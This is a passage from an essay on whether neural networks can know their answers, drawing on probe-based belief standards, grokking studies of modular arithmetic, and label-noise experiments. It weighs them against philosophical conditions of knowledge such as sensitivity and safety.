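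Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer a similar argument from Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that we can't infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, not for having true beliefs, but tracking the truth turned out to be useful. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. As Herrmann and Levinstein admit, this doesn't show that any model has beliefs, but it does show that we can't rule them out just by describing how a model was trained.

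They propose to look inside the model for something that marks statements as true or false. Researchers do this with a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal state and tries to decode what the model takes to be true. What the probe finds counts as more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
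- Coherence: it gives matching results for statements that mean the same, and opposite results for a statement and its negation.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, so changing it changes what the model does.

Each standard is too weak by itself. One group trained probes for accuracy and got over 80% right on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Another group found that a model represented truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

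A network that has only memorized sums modulo 113 does badly by these standards. It never receives a statement to judge, so nothing in it has to mark statements as true or false. It also isn't coherent. If it has stored the answer for 100 and 50, there is only a 30% chance that it was also trained on 50 and 100. Otherwise, its answer for that pair is only a guess, even though the sum is the same.

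The pupil's belief about the date of the Battle of Hastings is connected to her other beliefs. She will say that the battle came before the French Revolution and that nobody alive today fought in it. Someone who could only say "1066" on hearing "Hastings", with no idea whether this was before or after 1789, would have stored the date without believing it. A pure lookup network also lacks these connections, which seems to be the best reason to deny that it knows its answers, but this is not an objection to rote learning as such. Language models have far more such connections than a lookup network, though they can answer wrongly when someone rewords the question.

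However, the accuracy standard would treat two networks differently even if they stored statements in exactly the same way, one from a good encyclopedia and the other from a book full of errors. The second would fail the standard and might therefore count as having no beliefs, though it would be more natural to say that it has many false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but reject this for large models because reasonableness is harder to test. They allow that it may be the better standard for a model trained on specially chosen or artificial data, which most memorization experiments use.

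Krzanowski and Lipińska could reply that a state that meets all four standards still isn't a mental state. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that it is. They ask when it is *useful* to describe a model as having beliefs, and such a description may be all we need to predict what the model will do next. If belief also requires a mind that takes things to be true, no probe could settle whether a network has beliefs until we knew what it takes to have a mind.

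### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a statement when it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. Almost any trained network believes something in this sense. One of their definitions therefore asks for a stronger kind of belief, in which the statement also has to fit with everything else the model believes. If $B(p)$ means that the model believes $p$, the three conditions are

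$$B(p), \qquad B(q) \text{ for every } q \text{ that follows from } p, \qquad \text{no } q \text{ with } B(q) \text{ and } q \Rightarrow \neg p$$

They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model doesn't know that they are.

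This is too harsh. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalization that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", and a zoologist who knows about the platypus could still say it. When Fierro and colleagues asked the model to explain step by step, it correctly said that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. The second condition is also impossible for people to meet, because anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet.

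The model passed two of the other tests. Its explanation was correct, so Fierro and colleagues counted its belief as justified. It also passed a looser version of the first test, which asks only that the relevant consequences are probably right. They then asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2:

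| Knowledge is ... | Philosopher cited | Philosophers' ratings | Computer scientists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| true belief | Sartwell | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | Nozick | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic notion that we can't define through others | Williamson | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| true belief that comes from intellectual virtue | Zagzebski | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
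| belief that helps to make correct predictions | Austin | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

For brevity, the survey left out the requirement that a true belief fit with the person's other beliefs, so the first row doesn't measure support for the platypus test.

In 2024, 11% of the philosophers surveyed said that the language models of the time had knowledge in practice, and 54% said they did not. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More respondents said that language models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. All 105 respondents were volunteers, who mostly came through mailing lists. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists, so the 11% and the 34% amount to roughly 6 and 13 people.

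The list of definitions has no sensitivity or safety condition, although it cites Nozick, the best-known defender of sensitivity, and Williamson, a leading defender of safety. It classifies Nozick's account as justified true belief, but he meant his two conditionals to replace the justification condition. Fierro and colleagues write that Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which described justified beliefs that are true only by luck, challenged Nozick's definition. Nozick published his account 18 years after that paper, and its conditions exclude many such cases.

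This omission affects the result for memorized answers. To show that a model's true belief is justified, Fierro and colleagues require either sound reasoning or a training text that unambiguously states the answer. Suppose someone filled in a list of capitals by drawing names from a hat, and happened to draw Canberra for Australia. The list states the answer unambiguously, so a network that memorized it would meet the requirement. To identify the problem, we would have to know what the network would have answered if a different name had been drawn, and we can't find that out by asking the trained network more questions about Australia.

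## What changes when a network moves from memorizing to a rule?

Asking a trained network more questions often doesn't show how it produced an answer, but researchers can sometimes find out by examining its internal workings. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks that first memorize part of an arithmetic table and much later learn the rule behind it. These networks answer the training questions correctly both before and after the change, so researchers can study what a rule adds to answers that were already correct.

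### Right answers a million steps late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late jump, in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on tables for operations such as addition and division on a clock with 97 hours. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 12 comes after 11. The network could learn about a number only from the equations containing it.

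In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). It showed very little success on the held-out half before step 100,000, and held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose until about step 100,000, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to stop the run and conclude that the network could only memorize.

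The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In one task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When it was trained on 25–30% of the table of combinations, removing 1% of the data added 40–50% to the time it needed to learn the rule. For another operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never got beyond memorizing in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. Power and colleagues remark that the data are effectively random to such a network, even though a short formula generates every entry.

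Grokking also happens outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and prevented it in arithmetic. They attribute the delay in generalizing to the size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but held-out loss is low only when their size is in a middle range, so a network can fit its training data long before its weights reach that range.

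### Addition by turning round a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds modulo 113 after the jump. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. It does this at several frequencies $k$, and at frequency $k$ the number $n$ becomes $kn/113$ of a full turn. At frequency 14, the number 100 comes to twelve full turns plus 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°. The number 50 comes to six full turns plus 22/113, or 70.1°. The network represents only the sine and cosine of each angle, which are the same however many full turns come first.

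2. It adds the two angles with the standard identities of trigonometry. If $w = 2\pi k/113$, these are

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 100 and 50, the cosine is $(-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$ and the sine is $(0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) \approx -0.504$. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles.

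3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score according to how well its angle fits:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The number 37 comes to four full turns plus 66/113, which is also 210.3°, so its score is 1, the highest possible.

4. It adds up the scores from the different frequencies. One frequency would leave too little room for error, because at frequency 14 the number 45 lies only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 45 lies almost opposite.

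The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies. If we give them equal weight (the network's own weighting is slightly uneven), four of the 113 possible answers score as follows:

| Possible answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
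| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The numbers 150 and 37 differ by 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so they have the same angle. The network therefore works without a step that subtracts 113 when the sum is too large.

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions inside the network that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Four more networks that started from different random weights learned the same method with different frequencies.

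### The rule forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, so they could look for them earlier in training, using two measurements. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its scores. A low value means that the rule already works by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. Stored answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing these five does little harm to a network that relies on storage but badly harms one that relies on the rule.

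| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets all its training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as it has since epoch 1,400, but the source of the training answers gradually changes from storage to the rule. Held-out accuracy stays low for so long because leftovers of memorization distort the scores on unseen pairs, and it jumps when training removes those leftovers. If we keep only the key frequencies, held-out accuracy improves well before the full network's does.

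A drawback of these measurements is that they depend on knowing the final algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen, and analyzing even this one small network took a lot of manual work.

### Why storage becomes the costlier solution

A network that already gets every training answer right might seem to have no reason to change. But the training loss isn't quite zero, and most of these experiments also use *weight decay*, a penalty for large weights. Varma and colleagues write the total as

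$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The first term falls as the network gives right answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. The second term rises with the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When two circuits both give the right training answers, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

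Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each new training pair, so it needs larger weights to keep its scores up. The adding circuit already handles the new pair and needs no change. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient when there are very few pairs, but less efficient than the rule above some critical number. On this account, grokking occurs when there are more pairs than that number and the network takes longer to learn the rule than to memorize the answers.

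To measure how large the weights must be for storage alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. Those networks did need larger weights for larger datasets, whereas the weights needed for the adding circuit stayed the same size. From their account, they also predicted that a network could lose the rule. They trained networks on the whole table, so that every answer was right, and then continued the training on a small part of it. With few enough pairs, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The smaller set contained only correct sums that the networks had already seen, so leaving out the other sums was enough to make storage the solution that needed smaller weights.

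They also predicted that near the critical number a network might end up partway between the two. In 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least 6 ended that way, including one with a held-out accuracy of 83%. But the critical number is not very well defined. Networks that had already learned the rule still answered about 70% of the held-out pairs correctly after further training on only 800–1,000 pairs. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to do as well. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified.

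They predict that the strength of weight decay affects how soon the rule takes over but not how much data it needs. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues does not fit this neatly. On a clock with 53 hours, their networks never learned to add with weight decay at the usual strength, but did when it was five times as strong. The weaker setting might also have worked if the runs had been longer.

This account can't be complete, because the famous run on division modulo 97 used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has some other, weaker tendency towards small weights. Chan and colleagues explain the delay by comparing the memorizing network to glass, which cooled too fast to settle into its most stable state. In their experiments, the weights hardly moved once the network had memorized its data. Randomly exchanging about 1% of the weights within each layer shortened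 the delay considerably, and so did adding a lot of random noise. This supports the idea that the network is stuck rather than lacking pressure to change. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns which solution needs smaller weights and the other how quickly training can reach it.

### Learning to add from 1 + 1 = 2

The smallest example of grokking has two weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) takes a model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains it on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Starting from −1 and 1, the model first reaches weights of about 0 and 2. It then gives the right answer for 1 + 1, but for 3 + 5 it gives 10, because it doubles the second number and ignores the first.

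From then on, the example has almost no effect except to keep the sum of the weights near 2, while weight decay reduces the sum of their squares. That sum of squares is smallest when both weights are 1, since $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ while, for example, $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. The model reaches these weights after a few hundred steps, and then it adds any two numbers correctly. Musat proves that larger networks behave similarly if weight decay is very weak, shrinking their weights by the most direct route that leaves the training answers unchanged.

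The model learned addition because addition happens to be the fit with the smallest weights. The model's only example fits doubling the second number equally well. If doubling had been the intended operation, the model would have had the right rule early on, and weight decay would then have replaced it with a wrong one.

### How much data and how large a network?

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The networks were of a simpler type than transformers. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy, and for those Kataria fitted the number of steps it took:

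$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

Here $H$ is the width of the network, $D$ the share of the table used for training, $\eta$ the size of each adjustment and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data brings the change about 4.1 times sooner ($2^{2.04}$), while doubling the width brings it only 1.2 times sooner. This fits well with the idea that storage takes more resources as the data grows.

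The formula explains about 73% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), and it probably fails when data are scarce. Under the formula, going from 30% of the table to 29% should add about 7% to the time. Power and colleagues measured a 40–50% increase in that range, though for a different task and type of network. Kataria also describes a sharp boundary in weight decay, below which a network cannot generalize however long it trains. That claim seems too strong, because a good share of the runs succeeded even at the weakest setting.

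Another possible explanation of when networks learn a rule is that they run out of room to store answers. Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure that room in 2025, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted it to small transformers. They train a network on $n$ random labels, which it can get right only by storing them, and calculate

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)\right)$$

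where $V$ is the number of possible labels and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability the network gives to the label of example $i$. A network that guesses evenly scores zero, and one that is certain of every label scores $n\log_2 V$ bits. As $n$ grows, the total eventually stops rising, and its highest value is the network's capacity. For their transformers, capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per weight, though other designs may store more or less.

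When a network trains on half the table for division modulo 113, the 6,328 training answers take about 43,300 bits to store, so it should need roughly 55,000 weights to memorize them. A much smaller network fails on both the training pairs and the held-out ones. But the smallest networks that got nearly all the pairs in both sets right had slightly fewer weights than memorizing the training answers would require, which suggests that they had learned something shorter than the list of answers.

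Song and Ye found that many networks with more than 55,000 weights, which gave them enough room to memorize, still learned to divide without any delay. Whether a network memorizes first seems to depend on which solution it reaches sooner, not just on whether it has room. According to the curve Song and Ye fitted, storing random labels took about 3,100 epochs when the labels filled half of a network's capacity, but only about 37 when they filled a tenth. Learning to divide speeds up much less as networks grow. Consistent grokking therefore begins at around the size where memorizing becomes faster than learning to divide, although the match isn't exact. From these trends, Song and Ye predicted that no size of network would grok every time for clocks with more than about 168 hours, and none of the sizes they tried did so for clocks with 197 or 199 hours.

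A network doesn't have to memorize answers before it learns the rule. Nanda and colleagues also saw this with addition, where networks trained on at least 60% of the sums in the table learned the rule with no delay.

### Is grokking a gain in reasoning?

The late jump looks like a sudden insight, and researchers have hoped it might make networks better at reasoning. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that combine two facts. For example, to say what year Barack's wife was born, a network has to link Barack to Michelle and Michelle to 1964.

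They invented 40,000 facts of this kind and trained transformers on all of them, but for 2,000 of the facts they left out every question that combined the fact with another one. The networks learned the training questions within about 100,000 steps. After another 200,000, the middle layers encoded the right intermediate person for held-out questions too, but the final answers to those questions became reliably right only after a million steps.

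Long before the late jump, the network reached the intermediate person in the same way for the combined questions it had trained on. When the researchers added training questions that used the 2,000 facts in both positions, a network also followed this path for those facts within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. He and colleagues conclude that grokking connects memorized facts to a path that already existed, rather than bringing a new way of reasoning.

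In another run, they added questions that used those facts only in the second position. Held-out accuracy again rose late, but the middle layers didn't contain the intermediate person, so the network must have reached its answers in some other way. Varma and colleagues also produced a typical grokking curve in a simulation with two lookup tables, one complete and one right only on the training questions, by making the complete table more efficient but slower to learn. So a late jump in held-out accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has learned a rule.

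Even the networks that used the intermediate person were limited in how they could combine facts. When He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts, the networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question but not as the second. Someone who understood how to combine facts could use a new fact in either step.

These results challenge the arithmetic findings less than they may seem to. The network that avoided the delay had extra training questions, so it learned from examples what the other had to learn by training for longer. The comparison also shows only that both networks pass through the same intermediate person, and they could still reach that person in different ways. He and colleagues used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, and they say the results may not extend to ordinary transformers. In modular addition, moreover, the network retrieves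 the training answers from storage at first and computes them with the rule later.

### Did the network come to know its training answers?

Suppose the pair 100 and 50 was in Nanda and colleagues' training data. The network outputs 37 at epoch 1,400 and again at epoch 14,000. If it can know anything, did it come to know this sum between those epochs?

On several accounts of knowledge, nothing relevant has changed. The answer is equally correct and useful at both epochs. Nozick's third condition and Sosa's version of safety give the same result at both, because the sum could not have been different. An account based on the source of the label also gives the same result, because the label came from correct arithmetic all along. Anyone who thinks a pupil knows a date she learned by rote from a good book should say the network already knew the sum at epoch 1,400.

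The accounts that distinguish the two stages depend on more than this one answer. Nozick's fourth condition distinguishes them if we count other random choices of training pairs as close possibilities, because at epoch 1,400 the answer still depends on this pair having been chosen. The pair's memorization score, which measures that dependence, falls from about 0.99 at epoch 1,400 to about zero at epoch 14,000. Williamson's version of safety also distinguishes the stages if we describe the method broadly enough to count errors on other sums.

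Epoch 9,000 is harder to judge, because the training answers now come largely from the adding circuit but the network still fails on most held-out pairs. Its answer of 37 is already safe if its method is the circuit. But if its method is whatever the whole network does when given a sum, the answer becomes safe only once the cleanup has removed what remains of the memorization, even though the cleanup doesn't make the circuit any better at adding.

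A child who has memorized the multiplication table already knows that 7 × 8 = 56 before she learns to multiply. Learning to multiply gives her another way to reach that answer, and many products that aren't in the table. This seems the best description of the network too, except that the child normally keeps what she memorized. The network has lost most of its stored answers by epoch 14,000, so if it still knows that 100 + 50 makes 37, it now knows this only because it can add.

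## Does a network trained on wrong labels still hold the right answers?

When Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add, its new method gave the same training answers it had already stored, because every label was correct. To make the calculated and stored answers differ, researchers add label noise by deliberately replacing a share of the training labels with wrong ones. If the pair 100 and 50 is labeled 80, a network that has stored the label answers 80, while a network that adds modulo 113 answers 37. A network that has both stored the label and learned to add still gives only one answer. If that answer is 80, the network may seem to know the right answer despite giving the wrong one.

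### Adding correctly while repeating false sums

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on half of the 9,409 sums on a clock with 97 hours (addition modulo 97). They gave 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, a random label, and only about 17 of those labels would be right by chance.

With nothing to discourage memorizing, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training labels, including the wrong ones. It also got nearly all the held-out sums right. Weight decay, the penalty for large weights, changed its answers to the mislabeled pairs:

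| Strength of weight decay | Accuracy on the training labels | Held-out accuracy | Answers to mislabeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | the wrong labels |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | some wrong labels, some true sums |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | the true sums |
| 20 | guessing | guessing | guessing |

At a penalty strength of 15, the network gave the true sum for pairs that were always mislabeled in training, so it scored higher on unseen sums than on its training labels. Networks trained with such penalties first fit the wrong labels and later stop fitting them. At a strength of 20, the network also learned to add, but its weights then kept shrinking until it could do nothing.

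Weight decay favors the true sums without any information about which labels are wrong, because storing so many random labels takes larger weights than adding does.

### Telling the two kinds of neuron apart

A neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the result. Here each neuron has 97 weights for the first number, 97 for the second and 97 leading to the possible answers. The adding method places the numbers around a circle, so the weights of a neuron used for it rise and fall in a regular wave as the number goes from 0 to 96. Storing individual random labels doesn't require this pattern.

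To measure how regular a set of weights is, Doshi and colleagues split it into 97 wave components and calculate what physicists call the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_{k=1}^{97} s_k^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the total squared strength in component $k$. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the strength and 1/97 if all components have equal shares. A neuron's score is the average ratio over its three sets of weights. In the network that both added and memorized, the 500 neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

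The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually lost the wrong labels but kept the held-out sums and the correctly labeled training pairs. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, it lost the held-out sums and many correctly labeled training pairs, but still reproduced the wrong labels. This suggests that the network had mostly computed its correct training answers and stored only the exceptions.

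### A filter that recovers the sums

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used far more noise. They trained two-layer networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, only about 1,277 of the 6,384 training labels are right. But the true rule still fits more labels than any other simple rule does, because the 5,107 wrong labels are scattered over all the other possible answers. "The sum plus one", for example, fits only about 46. If every wrong label had been one too high, "the sum plus one" would have fitted all 5,107, and the networks would presumably have learned it instead.

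The networks have so many wrong labels to reproduce that they seem to fail at addition on held-out sums. To test whether the networks had learned addition anyway, Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights leading to the answers. They kept that frequency in all three sets of the neuron's weights and deleted the other frequencies. The filtered networks got nearly all the held-out sums right, even when 80% of the training labels had been wrong. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on held-out sums.

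The effect was smaller in a transformer, where they kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the final weights, which produce the scores for the possible answers:

| Transformer | Correct training labels | Wrong training labels | Held-out sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| after filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

Selecting whole neurons also worked less well than filtering inside each neuron. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how periodic they were, or by the largest contribution each could make to a score, then kept however many top neurons worked best on a separate set of correct sums. This improved held-out accuracy much less than the filter did, and mainly when there was little noise. Filtering only the selected neurons also worked less well than filtering all of them. The rule must therefore be spread over many neurons, including some that mostly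 serve memorization.

This is less clear-cut than the two groups that Doshi and colleagues found at 35% noise. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues report distinct sets of neurons for memorizing and generalizing in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. They could steer the models towards either behaviour by intervening on those neurons. However, a neuron that mainly contributes to one behaviour may also contribute to the other.

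### Which answer comes first?

At the very start of training, Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to the right and wrong labels pulling the weights in partly opposite directions. When every adjustment uses the whole training set, each example in the smaller, wrongly labeled group gets a stronger push.

They report the same early lead for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 5% noise, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch and 2.86% of the right ones. These figures are weak evidence that it had learned any wrong labels. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that gets 97.14% of the digits wrong will match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance (97.14 ÷ 9). The results for addition are more convincing, since chance matches there are below 1%.

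A small language model learned the true answers before it learned the wrong labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong labels. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but its label might be 7143. By step 4,000 the model gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabeled pairs, although it had never been shown those answers. It began to give the wrong labels only after step 5,000.

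The true answers could still be found inside the model. Du and colleagues took the model's final step, which turns its internal state into an answer, and applied it to the states in earlier layers, looking only at the first digit. In the second-to-last layer, they got the true digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

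The change from memorization can be small. One neuron in the model normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. On this pair, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, but its general pattern of responses stayed much the same.

A second task gives better evidence that the wrong answers depend partly on the reasoning that leads to the right ones. Du and colleagues asked another model questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and labeled some of them with the wrong person. A model could memorize a wrong name without working out who Adam's mentor is. Yet when the researchers erased the mentor from the model's internal state, it became much worse at producing the memorized wrong name. Its performance fell even more on held-out questions, where it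 had to find the right name.

### Reading true labels out of image networks

Photographs and drawings have no short formula like addition, so researchers need another way to look for the right answers. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on images, some with random labels, and then built a decoder for each layer. For each class, they took the layer's activity on all the training images given that label, correctly or not, and found the directions in which the activity varied most. The decoder assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit the activity that image produces in the layer.

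One network trained on handwritten digits, with about 72% of the training labels changed, got 34% of the held-out images right, while a decoder on its later layers got over 80%. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. The decoder used the same corrupted labels as the network, so it had no extra information about the correct labels.

A decoder on a middle layer could also recover the true labels of images that the network had memorized with wrong ones. With 36% of the digit labels changed, the decoder gave the true label for over 90% of the training images. Even if it was right about every correctly labeled image, it must also have been right about more than 70% of the mislabeled ones.

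Decoding the right answers from a network doesn't prove that training put them there. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same decoder to untrained networks with random weights. The decoder did significantly better than chance, even though the networks' own outputs did not. Images of a 7 differ from images of a 3, and some of that difference remains after the images pass through random weights.

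The result is even harder to interpret when the decoder is trained on true labels. In the 2025 work, such a decoder got 95% of held-out digits right from a network whose training labels had all been random. Nothing in that network's training indicated which shapes people call "7", so that information must have come from the decoder's labels. The same problem could affect any program that people train on their own labels to report what a network believes.

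In a stronger test in the 2026 work, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the weights in the network's final step with new ones calculated from its inner activity and the corrupted labels. In many cases, the network itself then got more held-out images right without further training. But the new weights often made ResNet-18, the most modern design they tried, less accurate, especially when few labels were wrong.

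### Did the filter supply the answer?

A clever enough program could get correct sums out of any network by doing the addition itself. If the frequency filter worked this way, we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

The filter assumes only that the rule consists of waves, not which rule it is. Liu and Lu also applied it to networks trained on subtraction, and it recovered differences instead of sums. The information that distinguishes addition from subtraction must therefore have come from the networks. They found it in the timing of the waves. In each neuron trained on addition, the shift of the answer's wave is roughly the sum of the shifts of the waves for the two numbers, while for subtraction it is roughly their difference.

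Even so, filtering neurons by how periodic they are required knowing in advance that modular addition has a solution made of waves, as Liu and Lu acknowledge. The same filter gives no noticeable improvement for multiplication. It also raises held-out accuracy in networks trained entirely on correct labels, so it may partly work by improving an imperfect rule rather than uncovering a hidden one.

Other evidence doesn't depend on knowing the form of the rule. Weight decay led the network of Doshi and colleagues to give the true sums, and the model of Du and colleagues gave them before it memorized anything. When Liu and Lu replaced the fixed function inside every neuron with a different one after training, accuracy on held-out sums stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Together, these results make it very likely that the rule is in the arithmetic networks themselves.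 The case for the image networks is weaker because a decoder can find something even in an untrained network.

### Unsafe outputs and a safe rule

A network that answers 80 for 100 + 50 doesn't know the sum, because its answer is false. Sensitivity and safety matter for the training answers that are right.

Take the network of Doshi and colleagues that repeats its wrong labels. If it gives the true sum for a training pair, this is because that pair escaped the noise. Had the noise fallen differently, there would have been about a 35% chance of a wrong label, and the network would have repeated it. On Williamson's version of safety, which counts false answers to the same question, the network doesn't know this sum. But its answers to held-out pairs don't depend on where the noise fell, so they are safe. Oddly, the network seems to know the sums it never trained on better than the ones it did.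 (If the choice of training pairs could also have been different, the risk is about 17% for both kinds of pair, because each had an even chance of being in the training set.)

With strong weight decay, the network also gives the true sum for training pairs, whatever their labels were. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) offers a measure of how much a model's predictions depend on the labels once the true class is fixed. This dependence is zero for a network that always gives the true answer.

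The adding circuit inside the network is safe in the same way, even where the network's output is wrong, because it would give 37 for 100 and 50 under almost any draw of the noise. Testing for sensitivity adds nothing here, since the sum could not have been different.

Sensitivity does apply to images, but it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a network has stored the label "truck" for a photograph of a frog. If the photograph had shown a horse, the activity in the network's inner layers would have been different, and a good decoder would have output "horse". But the pixels would have been different too, and nobody thinks a photograph knows what it shows. A network's inner state can therefore depend on what a photograph shows without the network knowing what it shows.

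### Whose answer is 37?

Sensitivity and safety are conditions on beliefs, so the adding circuit's reliability counts as knowledge only if the network in some sense believes what the circuit computes. The circuit clearly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use for held-out sums, since the network relies on it to produce its output. For the mislabeled pair, the circuit still contributes to the scores, but the stored label outweighs it.

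The pupil who writes "Canberra" only for the marks would still book a flight to Sydney to see the parliament, so her belief differs from her answer. A network that only does sums has no other behaviour in which 37 could show up, so saying that it believes 37 would not help explain anything it does with this pair.

The models of Du and colleagues are a partial exception, because an intermediate step towards the right name (working out who Adam's mentor is) also helps to produce the wrong one. This is evidence that the models have the intermediate fact, but much weaker evidence that they believe the right name when they give the wrong one.

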